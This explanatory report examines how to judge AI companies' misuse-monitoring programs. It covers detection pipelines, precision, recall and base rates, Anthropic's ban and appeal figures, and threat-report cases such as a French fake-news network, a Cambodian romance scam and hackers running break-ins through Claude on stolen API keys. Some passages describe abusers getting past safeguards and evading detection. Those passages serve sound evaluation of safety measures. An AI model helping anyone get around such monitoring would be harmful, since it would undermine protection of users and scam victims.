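# How to tell whether safety monitoring at AI companies works

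## What AI companies' monitoring programs do and what it means for them to work

AI companies that offer chatbots to the public watch for misuse. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use software to scan conversations for signs of fraud, hacking, child sexual abuse, planned violence and other things their rules forbid. Staff review part of what the software flags. The company may then warn the user, close the account or, in a few cases, tell the police. The software, the reviewers and the rules they enforce make up a monitoring program.

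Companies report on these programs mostly by counting the actions they took. For example, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. A program could ban that many accounts and prevent a great deal of harm or almost none. Telling which requires some knowledge of how the programs run, a few definitions and a little arithmetic.

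### One conversation, from flag to referral

Suppose a man spends several evenings asking a chatbot about his former workplace. He asks when the building opens, then how many guards a site of that size usually has, then about rifles. Each question could be innocent. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a public description of how the company handles threats of violence, treats such cases as hard because a single message may look harmless when the pattern across a long conversation or several conversations does not.

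Software scans the exchange first. OpenAI says it uses classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Reports from other users can also start a case. Because checking every message carefully would be slow and expensive, companies run simpler checks before more thorough ones. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a safety document released with the model in April 2026, describes a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model identifies which kind of threat the reply might serve and blocks the reply if the risk is high.

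*Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a similar system at Anthropic. Several classifiers run at once, each checking for one type of harm. When a classifier flags something, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. Some abuse is visible only across many requests, such as a spam operation made up of ten thousand requests that each look harmless. To find this kind of abuse, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then searches the summaries for worrying accounts.

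In the next step, a trained reviewer reads the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and the account's earlier behavior, and can dismiss the flag, escalate it or find a violation. It is unclear how many flags get this review. OpenAI's community safety page describes trained staff routinely assessing flagged accounts and conversations. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that staff "may review flagged content", and the GPT-5.5 system card limits manual review of suspicious cybersecurity accounts to "certain cases". Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* says that human reviewers audit the automated systems and decide edge cases. An evaluator would want to know what share of bans a person reviewed, because human review greatly changes the error rate.

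If the reviewer finds a violation, the company chooses a penalty, ranging from a warning to a ban, which the user can appeal. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes an intermediate step, in which the company applies more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly break the rules and lifts the filters after a period of better behavior. In its system card, OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" for cybersecurity, where network defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions.

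A banned user can try to open another account. OpenAI therefore also bans the person's other accounts and tries to detect new ones, and Anthropic has defenses against fraudulent sign-ups. A ban prevents very little if the user soon returns, but neither company's description includes a success rate for these measures.

For most users, the matter ends there. OpenAI sends a limited subset of cases to a deeper investigation, where staff assess the risk against structured criteria. The company keeps those criteria flexible because a person planning an attack may never mention the target, the means and the timing to a chatbot. It notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm ...", which is called a referral. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, raised the question of where OpenAI should set the threshold for referrals. If the man asking about his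 workplace falls below the threshold, he loses his account, but the company doesn't report him to anyone outside it.

### Refusal is a separate safeguard

The chatbot might also have declined to answer him. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and this training shapes the reply itself, so it would work even on a service that kept no logs and employed no reviewers. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) classifies the model's trained behavior as "safety-by-design" and detection and enforcement as "safety by operation".

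One case from February 2026 involved both a refusal by the model and an account ban. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister. Sophia (2026) reported for Reuters that OpenAI also banned the account. The monitoring program shouldn't be credited with stopping ChatGPT from planning the campaign, because the refusal did that. The ban cut off the account's other uses of ChatGPT, including requests to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations.

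When a monitor blocks a reply halfway, the user sees something much like a refusal by the model, though the block came from the monitoring program. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI scores the model's own responses in one set of tests and the misuse monitor in another, and treats account enforcement as a further layer. Outsiders also need to separate these, because a better-trained model can reduce harm without changing the number of bans, and a company can ban thousands of people whom the model had already refused to help.

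### The vocabulary of measurement

An output measure counts what a program does. For example, Nimmo (2025), writing for OpenAI, reports that the company had disrupted and reported "over 40" abusive networks since February 2024. An outcome measure tracks the harm the program exists to reduce. Sophia's report describes a fake dating service, run with ChatGPT's help, that by OpenAI's estimate likely defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month. The number of accounts OpenAI closed in that case is an output. An outcome would be the number of men the same gang defrauded the following month, which OpenAI can see little of because the evidence is in bank transfers and on other companies' platforms.

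The World Economic Forum's *Making a Difference* (2024), a white paper by a coalition of platforms, regulators and civil society groups, uses a similar division. Its process metrics are close to outputs and its impact metrics are close to outcomes. Its risk metrics, such as the amount of harmful material on a service, fall between the two. The paper found that the figures platforms publish mostly describe internal moderation: removals, actions against accounts, appeals and restorations.

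Prevalence is the share of all use that breaks the rules, whether or not anyone caught it. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy before any other safeguard acted. That puts prevalence at 0.0466%, or about one output in 2,150. A per-output figure can't be used as a per-user figure, because one persistent user can produce hundreds of bad outputs. Companies can estimate prevalence by having reviewers check a random sample of conversations.

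The base rate is the share of the monitored population that a monitoring program is trying to find. If 1,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack, the base rate of attack planners is one in 100,000. Base rate and prevalence are the same when what the program is looking for is itself a violation and both figures count users.

Recall is the share of real violations that the program catches. If 1,000 accounts use a chatbot for romance scams and the company finds 600 of them, recall is 60%. It is the hardest of these quantities to measure because the company doesn't know how many violations it missed. Anthropic describes its threat intelligence work as a safety net for harms that its standard detection did not catch, so recall for the standard detection is below 100%, by an unknown amount. OpenAI tested the GPT-6 Astra monitor on a set of examples it had assembled. The examples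 were borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic conversations. A score on this set is useful, but it measures recall only on those examples, which can't include abuse that nobody at the company has thought of yet.

Precision is the share of flagged or banned cases that are real violations. If a company bans 1,000 accounts for fraud and 950 of them belong to fraudsters, precision is 95%. The company banned the other 50 by mistake.

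Counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened with the program and what would have happened without it. It is hard to measure. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how the company began investigating a Cambodia-based scam ring after a lead from WhatsApp, so WhatsApp already knew something about the ring and might have acted against it without OpenAI. The contribution also depends on how much the abuser needed the chatbot. Nimmo wrote that abusers mostly "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". In those cases, the contribution of a ChatGPT ban is how much it slows the scammer down, which may be a lot or a little.

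Displacement is harm that moves to another account, service or method instead of stopping. OpenAI observed in a report on scam operations that large scam centers very often try to restart after a disruption, changing some of their behavior, likely to evade detection. If a banned scammer uses a rival company's chatbot to write the same messages later that day, the first company can report a ban even though it hasn't helped the victims.

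### Why rare offenses produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a service has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom are planning violence. It has a good detector, which flags 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else.

The detector finds 900 of the 1,000 planners. Everyone else comes to 99,999,000 people, and 0.1% of them is 99,999. The company now has 100,899 flagged users, and its precision is

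900 ÷ (900 + 99,999) ≈ 0.9%.

More than 99 of every 100 flags fall on someone who is not planning a shooting. The detector wrongly flags only one in a thousand innocent people, but there are so many innocent people that the wrong flags far outnumber the correct ones. For a more common offense, such as one that 100,000 users commit, the same detector would make 90,000 correct flags and 99,900 wrong ones, so its precision would rise to about 47%. A company that demonstrates good precision against spam has therefore shown little about its precision against planned shootings.

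The example also shows why accuracy is not a useful measure. Accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that are correct, and this detector, with 100 missed planners and 99,999 false flags, is right about 99.9% of users. A detector that never flagged anybody would miss all 1,000 planners and still score 99.999%. This matters legally because the EU's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to report the "accuracy" of their moderation systems without defining the term precisely. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) argues that regulators should read it as precision and recall, since the loose wording allows for deficient reporting.

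No sensible company would ban 100,899 people, let alone report them to the police, when only 0.9% of them are real planners. So it adds human reviewers. Suppose they recognize 80% of the real planners among the flagged users and wrongly confirm 1% of the innocent ones. They then confirm 720 planners and about 1,000 innocent people, which raises precision from 0.9% to 42%, but they also clear 180 planners whom the software had flagged. Stricter reviewers, who demand more evidence, might recognize 60% of the planners and wrongly confirm 0.1% of the innocent users.

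| Stage | Planners caught | Planners missed | Innocent people caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 900 | 100 | 99,999 | 0.9% |
| Detector and reviewers | 720 | 280 | about 1,000 | 42% |
| Detector and stricter reviewers | 540 | 460 | about 100 | 84% |

The reviewers' error rates are invented, and the 1% may be too low. The innocent people who reach a reviewer are the ones whose conversations look most like planning, such as thriller writers, security guards and furious ex-employees. Reviewing 100,899 flags at ten minutes each would also take more than 16,000 hours. A company short of reviewers can raise the detector's threshold to send them fewer cases, but the detector will then miss more planners.

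A second stage can only remove people from the detector's list, so the recall of the whole program is the recall of the first stage multiplied by that of the second. In the middle row, that is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Companies that describe human review as a safeguard are right that it protects innocent people whom the software flagged, but it can't find planners whom the software missed.

### What a ban count is made of

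The same quantities determine how many accounts a company bans. Multiply the number of users by prevalence, counted per user, and the result is the number of violators. Multiply that by recall, and the result is the number of violators the company bans. Precision is that number divided by all bans, the mistaken ones included. Rearranged, this gives

bans = users × prevalence × recall ÷ precision.

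If the program with the ordinary reviewers bans everyone they confirm, the formula gives 100,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.72 ÷ 0.42, or about 1,700 bans, which matches the 720 planners and 1,000 innocent people in the table. The equation follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any program, as long as all four terms cover the same period and the same kind of violation.

That proviso is easy to break. Companies ban accounts rather than people, so a scammer who returns nine times after a first ban, and is banned each time, adds ten to the total. Anthropic's enforcement covers breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions as well as abuse, so its "prevalence" would have to include people whose only violation was using the service from an unsupported region. Definitions of prevalence also vary. Stamos (2026), in *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety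 Design*, a Stanford lecture, defines it as the bad content that got past the system, divided by all content. Applied to users, that definition gives a prevalence of one in a million for the detector in the example, while the definition used in the equation gives one in 100,000. Under Stamos's definition, a company's reported prevalence will fall whenever its detection improves, even if as many people attempt abuse as before.

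Suppose a smaller service, with 10 million users, bans 50,000 accounts in one half-year and 100,000 in the next. In the first period, 1% of users were abusers, recall was 40% and precision was 80%. The number of bans would double if the number of users, the share who are abusers, or recall doubled, or if precision halved, even with the other three unchanged.

| What changed | Bans | Abusers banned | Innocent users banned | Abusers still active |
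|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 50,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Users double to 20 million | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| Prevalence doubles to 2% | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| Recall doubles to 80% | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Precision halves to 40% | 100,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The published figure is identical in the last four rows. In one, the number of active abusers has fallen by two thirds. In two, it has doubled. In the last, the company has caught no more abusers but has removed 50,000 more innocent people. In practice, several of these changes will happen at once. For example, lowering a detector's threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision, and both effects increase the count.

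Falling counts are no easier to interpret, since fewer bans could mean that abusers have given up or have learned to avoid detection. The World Economic Forum paper makes the same point about harassment reports, which may drop because a platform has become safer or because users no longer trust the reporting process. It also cites Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A trust and safety team that had to show more bans each quarter could do so by tolerating more mistaken bans.

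To judge a monitoring program, someone has to find out how much abuse there was, how much of it the program caught, how many people it caught wrongly, and what would have happened without it. The same four questions apply to an airport checkpoint or a phone-records database. For AI, the first is still largely open. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity are limited. The fourth can't be answered by measuring prevalence, recall and precision, because a company could know all three exactly and still not know whether the scammers it banned went on to defraud the same number of people by other means.

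## Ban counts and takedown reports published by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. These counts cover every case but give almost no detail. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish threat reports, which describe in detail a small number of scams, hacking campaigns and propaganda operations that the companies found and shut down. The companies choose which cases to include.

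### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The number then rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. Anthropic also reports how many banned users appeal and how many bans it overturns.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned bans | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned bans per 100 appeals |
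|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

The last two columns are approximate, because Anthropic rounds its figures and some appeals probably concern bans from the previous period. But the share of appeals that succeeded rose from roughly 3% in 2025 to roughly 11% in the first half of 2026, which is too large a change for rounding to explain. Bans and appeals both grew about eightfold from the previous half-year, while overturned bans grew about 25-fold.

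### Why appeals do not give the error rate

If all bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were overturned, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. Counting only the overturned bans as wrong gives about 42,000 accounts, or 0.4% of all bans. There is no good reason to believe either estimate, and they differ by a factor of almost 30.

The higher estimate assumes that people who appeal are like people who don't. But a freelancer who has lost months of work has much more reason to appeal than a spammer with hundreds of throwaway accounts, so mistaken bans are probably more common among appeals than among bans in general. The lower estimate assumes that everyone who was wrongly banned appealed and won. Some of them will have opened another account or moved to a competitor instead, and Anthropic's reviewers will have rejected some valid appeals.

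Anthropic's published figures for the first half of 2026 fit an error rate of 0.5% and an error rate of 5% equally well. If 0.5% of its bans were wrong (57,000 accounts), 74% of the wrongly banned users would have to appeal and win to produce the 42,000 overturned bans. If 5% were wrong (570,000 accounts), only 7.4% would have to. In both cases, about 3% of the rightly banned users would have to appeal and lose to bring the number of appeals to 398,000.

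Anthropic could estimate what share of its bans are mistaken by drawing a random sample of banned accounts, including those whose owners never appealed, and having them reviewed by people who don't know the reason for the original ban. A thousand accounts would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 0.5% from one of 5%.

A ban may have been justified even if it is later overturned. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes hackers who stole API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use Claude, and ran their attacks through the victims' accounts. Closing such an account stops real abuse, but it also locks out a customer who did nothing wrong and should win an appeal.

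Identity checks might account for some of the rise in successful appeals. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs that someone is reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), which compares two versions of an Anthropic help page, shows that the company was introducing these checks for "a few use cases" in spring 2026. Someone who failed because of a blurred photograph could win an appeal by sending a clearer photograph. Anthropic's detectors might also have become less precise, or its appeal reviewers more generous. The company doesn't publish its reasons for overturning bans, so readers can't tell these explanations apart from the figures alone.

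### The eightfold rise in 2026

On the page that reports the 11.4 million bans, Anthropic does not explain the rise or break the total down by the rule that users broke.

The simplest explanation, a change in what Anthropic counts, can't by itself account for the jump in bans after the second half of 2025. For the two periods up to June 2025, the company described bans as a response to violations of its Usage Policy, which forbids things like fraud and hacking. Starting with the figures for the second half of 2025, it added violations of its consumer and commercial terms of service and of its policy on supported regions. The 690,000 bans of early 2025 therefore can't safely be compared with later figures. But the wider wording already applied to the 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025, before the jump. Anthropic may have begun to enforce the region policy much more strictly under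 the same wording.

The identity from the previous section, bans = users × prevalence × recall ÷ precision, helps estimate how much of the 7.9-fold rise in bans could come from mistaken bans. If the success rate of appeals were the true error rate, precision would have fallen from about 97% to 89%, which would raise the number of bans by only 8%. The product of users, prevalence and recall would still have to grow about 7.3-fold. For precision to explain the whole rise, it would have to drop to about 12%. Anthropic would then have banned some 10 million accounts by mistake and reinstated only 42,000 of them, which is hard to believe.

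Most of the rise must therefore come from more users, a larger share of users breaking the rules, or better detection. If each had nearly doubled, the count would have risen by about as much as it did. In that case, the number of abusers still active could have risen or fallen.

Mass-created accounts could also produce most of the rise without much change in the number of people who abuse Claude. Anthropic's threat report describes a man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. It also describes proxy services that create thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then resell access in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Chinese AI companies used these services for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic counted nearly 5,000 accounts in one pool used by Alibaba, 5,380 used by Moonshot, more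 than 1,500 used by Xiaomi and 273 used by Zhipu. These add up to about 12,000 accounts, or only 0.1% of the 11.4 million, but the wider market in fake accounts could explain a large part of the total. Anthropic doesn't say whether its count includes accounts it closed at sign-up, before anyone sent a message.

If fake accounts do make up most of the total, the count has little to do with the harms that worry the public. Anthropic based a separate study of hackers on 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. In only six of those months, it banned 1.45 million accounts overall. If the 832 were all of its cyber bans, they made up less than 0.06% of that total, and the company could catch twice as many hackers without visibly changing the published number.

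When Anthropic prepared to sell shares, it told investors that customers who broke its rules had brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, before it restricted or closed their accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). This estimate is closer to a measure of prevalence than a ban count is, because it expresses violations as a share of all business. It also gives little weight to throwaway accounts that never spent anything. But a few very heavy users could account for much of it, since Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. The estimate also covers only violations that Anthropic had found, and the company warned that the figure may change as it discovers more.

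The company also said that it had expanded its detection in August and September and expected the share to shrink. A smaller share could mean that Anthropic is catching violators sooner, before they have spent much. It could also mean that violators have learned to avoid detection, since the estimate leaves out customers whom Anthropic never identifies. The expansion came after the 11.4 million bans, so it can't have caused them, but it could make the next count even higher.

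### What the threat reports cover

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, so readers can't use the report to judge which kinds of abuse are common. For example, the PDF edition has 37 pages on hacking and four on scams and fraud, but Anthropic's users could still include far more scammers than hackers.

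OpenAI has published takedown reports since early 2024, including one by Nimmo in October 2025. Its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, contains eight case studies and discussions of romance scams, fake law firms and covert propaganda. OpenAI has since published shorter reports on individual operations.

Both companies say they publish to help others. Anthropic writes that it has a responsibility to disclose misuse of its services. It hopes the disclosures will help other developers recognize the same patterns on their own platforms and give governments a clearer view of new threats. OpenAI wants its industry and the wider public to be better able to identify and avoid such threats. Its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* adds a political reason, which is that OpenAI's mission requires it to disrupt attempts by authoritarian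 governments to interfere in democratic societies. These aims don't include proving that monitoring works, so it would be unfair to call the reports failures for not proving it, and a mistake to cite them as proof.

### A network of fake news sites

In one case Anthropic reported, a single account rewrote and invented news stories for about 70 fake news websites. Anthropic traced the account to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The agency's software prompted Claude for articles in a fixed format and published them under the names of made-up journalists. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. About 70 accounts on X, one for each site, promoted the articles, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them.

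Several details showed that the sites were connected. Their domains had all been registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and the sites shared a hosting setup. On September 11, 2025, they published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic suspects that a client with a stake in that conflict may have paid for some of the work, but it could not confirm who the clients were.

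The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the ones Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real people. To rate the operation's reach, Anthropic used the Breakout Scale, a six-category framework from the Brookings Institution. Category One covers content that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. Anthropic put this network in Category Two because the content appeared on several platforms but never spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts.

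Anthropic concludes that it disrupted the operation early, before it could build an audience, but the dates make this uncertain. The network's operators created most of the X accounts in June and July 2025, and the report covers disruptions from December 2025 onward, so the network had probably been running for at least four months when Anthropic banned it. By then it had produced thousands of articles that hardly anyone read. The low rating doesn't show whether the ban made a difference. The network may have been failing on its own, in which case the ban prevented very little. But its operators designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings, which takes time, so readers might have arrived later.

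Anthropic's ability to judge these operations is also limited. It can watch someone plan a campaign and write the material, but once the material goes online, Anthropic can no longer observe the operation directly and relies on public research and data from other platforms.

### A romance scam run from Cambodia

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes "Date Bait", the company's name for the fake dating service mentioned in the previous section. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one business customer that used its models through an API. The scammers bought social media ads aimed at Indonesian men with an interest in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men on to Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT persuaded them to complete a series of paid "missions", each more expensive than the last. When a victim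 had paid as much as he could, the scammers blocked him.

OpenAI could see much of this because the scammers also used ChatGPT for office work. They had it translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and write daily reports that listed each target and how much they hoped to eventually take from him. A few gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

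The evidence of harm is much weaker. OpenAI writes that the scammers may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. It says these claims come mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT and that it could not verify them. Some targets may not have lost money, and workers may exaggerate their results when reporting to a supervisor. OpenAI's estimate of hundreds of victims a month, in the same case study, therefore goes further than its evidence supports. OpenAI also converts a demand for 20.5 million rupiah to $12,000, when it was worth roughly $1,200 at the time.

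There are no figures on what happened after the ban. The scammers still had their Telegram accounts, their website and presumably their list of targets. There is some outside evidence about another scam in the same report, in which people in Cambodia posed as American lawyers who could recover stolen money. The FBI and one of the impersonated law firms had publicly warned about it. Their warnings confirm that the scam existed and was serious enough to worry the authorities, but don't show how much it depended on ChatGPT.

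### Large operations that hardly used the model

An operation's reach can be a poor guide to how much banning its AI accounts matters. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian group that planted articles under invented bylines and a Russian group that ran a fake research center in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI placed the Russian operation in Category Five, the highest rating it had given to an operation it disrupted. But the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create the propaganda itself.

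Closing those accounts slowed the group's paperwork but probably had little effect on the research center, whose Latin American employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. OpenAI may also have lost its best way to observe the operation, since the internal reports were a main source of information about it. The public exposure that followed may have hurt the group more than losing ChatGPT did, but OpenAI's rating doesn't measure the damage from either.

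The same problem affects the highest-rated case Anthropic describes in detail, a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic placed it in Category Four because a radio station broadcast its material every day. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, had set up that station in 2017, years before Claude existed. Anthropic observes that influence operations reached the most real people when state media distributed them. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a similar pattern. Some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, apparently because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular.

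### Anthropic's attempt to measure uplift

For hacking, Anthropic tries to estimate what the AI contributed. It calls this uplift, defined as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", and considers whether AI helped an attacker work faster, reach more victims, or get deeper into their systems. This is the right thing to estimate, and few other published figures on misuse come close to measuring it.

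The takedown reports offer descriptions rather than measurements. Hackers whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organizations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them. A group in Changsha, China, which included two undergraduates, used Claude to search for unknown flaws in network equipment, and one of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic judges that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

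That judgment is probably broadly right. Anthropic's investigators can read the requests and see which steps Claude carried out, and a person working alone could not easily have attacked dozens of organizations by hand. But nobody knows how the same activist would have done without AI. He might have attacked five organizations and broken into two, or never started. Anthropic doesn't estimate this, so there is no number to compare with the 14. The report also cautions that more automation doesn't always mean more harm, because a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

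Uplift is the difference between what an attacker can do with AI and without it. A ban takes away only one company's AI, so an evaluator of Anthropic's monitoring would also need to know how much worse the attacker's next-best option is. The activist was already using more than one AI model, and public attack software lets anyone with access to a model build a similar system. If another model is nearly as good as Claude, banning someone from Claude could have little benefit even if the uplift from AI is enormous. The benefit could be almost as large as the full uplift if Claude is far ahead of everything else available to the attacker.

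### What case studies can establish

A well-documented case is good evidence that a threat exists. Anthropic's report describes attackers running whole break-ins through Claude, which shows that hackers use AI for more than asking questions. Outsiders sometimes confirm part of what a company reports. Microsoft had separately described the method that Russian spies used to infect hotel guests' devices over Wi-Fi, and the research project All Eyes on Wagner independently identified people in the Central African operation.

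Case studies also show how abuse works, which can help people who never saw the original conversations. OpenAI divides scams into three steps: making contact ("the ping"), stirring up emotion ("the zing") and taking the money ("the sting"). Banks and dating sites can look for the same steps. Anthropic published web addresses and account names from the fake news network, and an identifier that links the sites to one operator. Other companies can use these to remove accounts, and outside researchers can use them to check some of Anthropic's claims. Sharing this information may well prevent harm on other platforms, but neither company reports how often recipients acted on it.

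The reports contain very little information about recall. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) called its safeguards "generally effective" and then described criminals who had got around them. These cases can't support or refute that claim unless we know roughly how many other criminals tried. Each is partly a failure and partly a success, because the person was able to use Claude for a while before Anthropic noticed. The Central African operation gives a small clue about what Anthropic's own systems miss, since Anthropic found it only after a tip from outside, even though a radio station was broadcasting it daily. The activist who attacked European organizations ran his campaign on stolen keys for a month.

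The reports also don't usually show whether the people involved stopped. Anthropic expected the Bangladeshi fake-news producer to open new accounts, and when it banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. OpenAI has provided a partial follow-up in one case, an operation called Stop News, which it first reported in October 2024 and placed in Category Three. When OpenAI returned to the operation in 2025, it found that the main X account of one of its brands had 172 followers and that no post had more than four retweets, although its videos had done better, with about 255,000 views on YouTube. Repeating such checks for every operation six months after a ban would take little work and give better evidence of results than another case study. They would work best for propaganda, which is public, but parts of a propaganda operation can still stay hidden.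 In a case it called "Vague Focus", OpenAI could rate the public side of the operation but said it had too little evidence to judge the covert side.

The companies' interests may influence which cases they publish. OpenAI's June 2026 report covered Chinese accounts that blamed AI data centers for high electricity bills and others that spread false claims about the security of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI placed the second group in Category One, the lowest, and found that most of its posts got little or no response. OpenAI probably would not have reported on that group if it had targeted an unrelated company. Anthropic's long account of distillation concerns competitors copying its product, though Anthropic argues that this is also a safety matter because the copies lack its safeguards. These interests don't make the cases false, but a rise in the number of published cases about a subject may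 reflect the companies' concerns as much as the behavior of abusers.

### The transparency reports that two researchers asked for

In 2023, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI companies should publish transparency reports as social media companies do. They complained that the debate about the harms of AI was happening in a "data vacuum". They wanted companies to define each category of harmful output, explain how they detect it and report how often it occurred. They also wanted companies to describe their enforcement and their preventive measures, such as filters, and analyze how well each works.

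Anthropic and OpenAI now meet the first part of this request reasonably well, since they publish their rules and describe their detection systems in general terms. They publish much less about how often the rules are broken. Anthropic's half-yearly page gives one total for all kinds of violation, apart from a separate count of reports of child sexual abuse. Its report under the EU's Digital Services Act is more detailed but covers only certain features of Claude.ai. OpenAI's system cards estimate how often a model's outputs would break particular rules before other safeguards act, as in the harassment figure in the previous section. These estimates are close to what Narayanan and Kapoor wanted, but they don't show how much abuse remains after monitoring.

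The largest gap is the lack of any analysis of whether enforcement reduces abuse. Anthropic reports bans, appeals and overturned bans, and the threat reports describe individual successes. A useful analysis of fraud enforcement, for example, would estimate how many accounts were committing fraud, how many of them the company caught, how long it took to catch them and how many of the same people came back.

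Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted companies to report harms that ban counts cannot include because no user broke a rule. For example, someone might trust a chatbot's wrong advice about a divorce, or a chatbot might falsely accuse someone of a crime. A company's monitoring program could be excellent by every measure in use, and the company could still know nothing about how often these harms happen.

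They expected companies to object to the cost, the risk of embarrassment or lawsuits, and giving competitors information about how people use their products. They answered the objection about cost by saying that a company would need to analyze only a small sample of conversations, that software would do much of the sorting, and that the companies already employ people who do similar work. Companies could reasonably add that a detailed table of detection rates would show criminals which kinds of abuse are easiest to get away with. Companies could reduce that risk by publishing broad categories after a delay, or by giving the details only to a regulator.

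Anthropic could probably break down the 11.4 million bans by cause, such as fraud, hacking, fake sign-ups or unsupported regions, with little new work from records it already has. It estimated for investors what share of its revenue came from customers who broke its rules, so it can evidently link violations to particular accounts. With a breakdown, readers would know whether the eightfold rise had anything to do with dangerous use.

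## Child sexual abuse reports sent to the US clearinghouse

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish a separate count of the child sexual abuse reports they send to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC is a private nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline, the US clearinghouse for such reports. It passes the reports to police, who can find out what the user did and whether a child is in danger. But the police rarely report back, so neither the companies nor NCMEC knows how most cases ended.

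### From a company to the police

US law requires a company to report apparent child sexual abuse material, child sex trafficking or online enticement of a child when it learns of them on its service. Companies can use their own judgment about reporting threats of violence. But in *Testimony of Staca Shehan* (2026), Shehan, a vice president of NCMEC, told a Senate subcommittee that companies don't have to look for child sexual abuse material, remove it after reporting it, or send timely and detailed reports.

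NCMEC tries to work out where the offense took place and must make every report available to police. In the United States, many reports go to the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which specialize in these cases. But according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 77% of that year's reports concerned users abroad, 9% concerned users in the United States, and the rest had no known origin.

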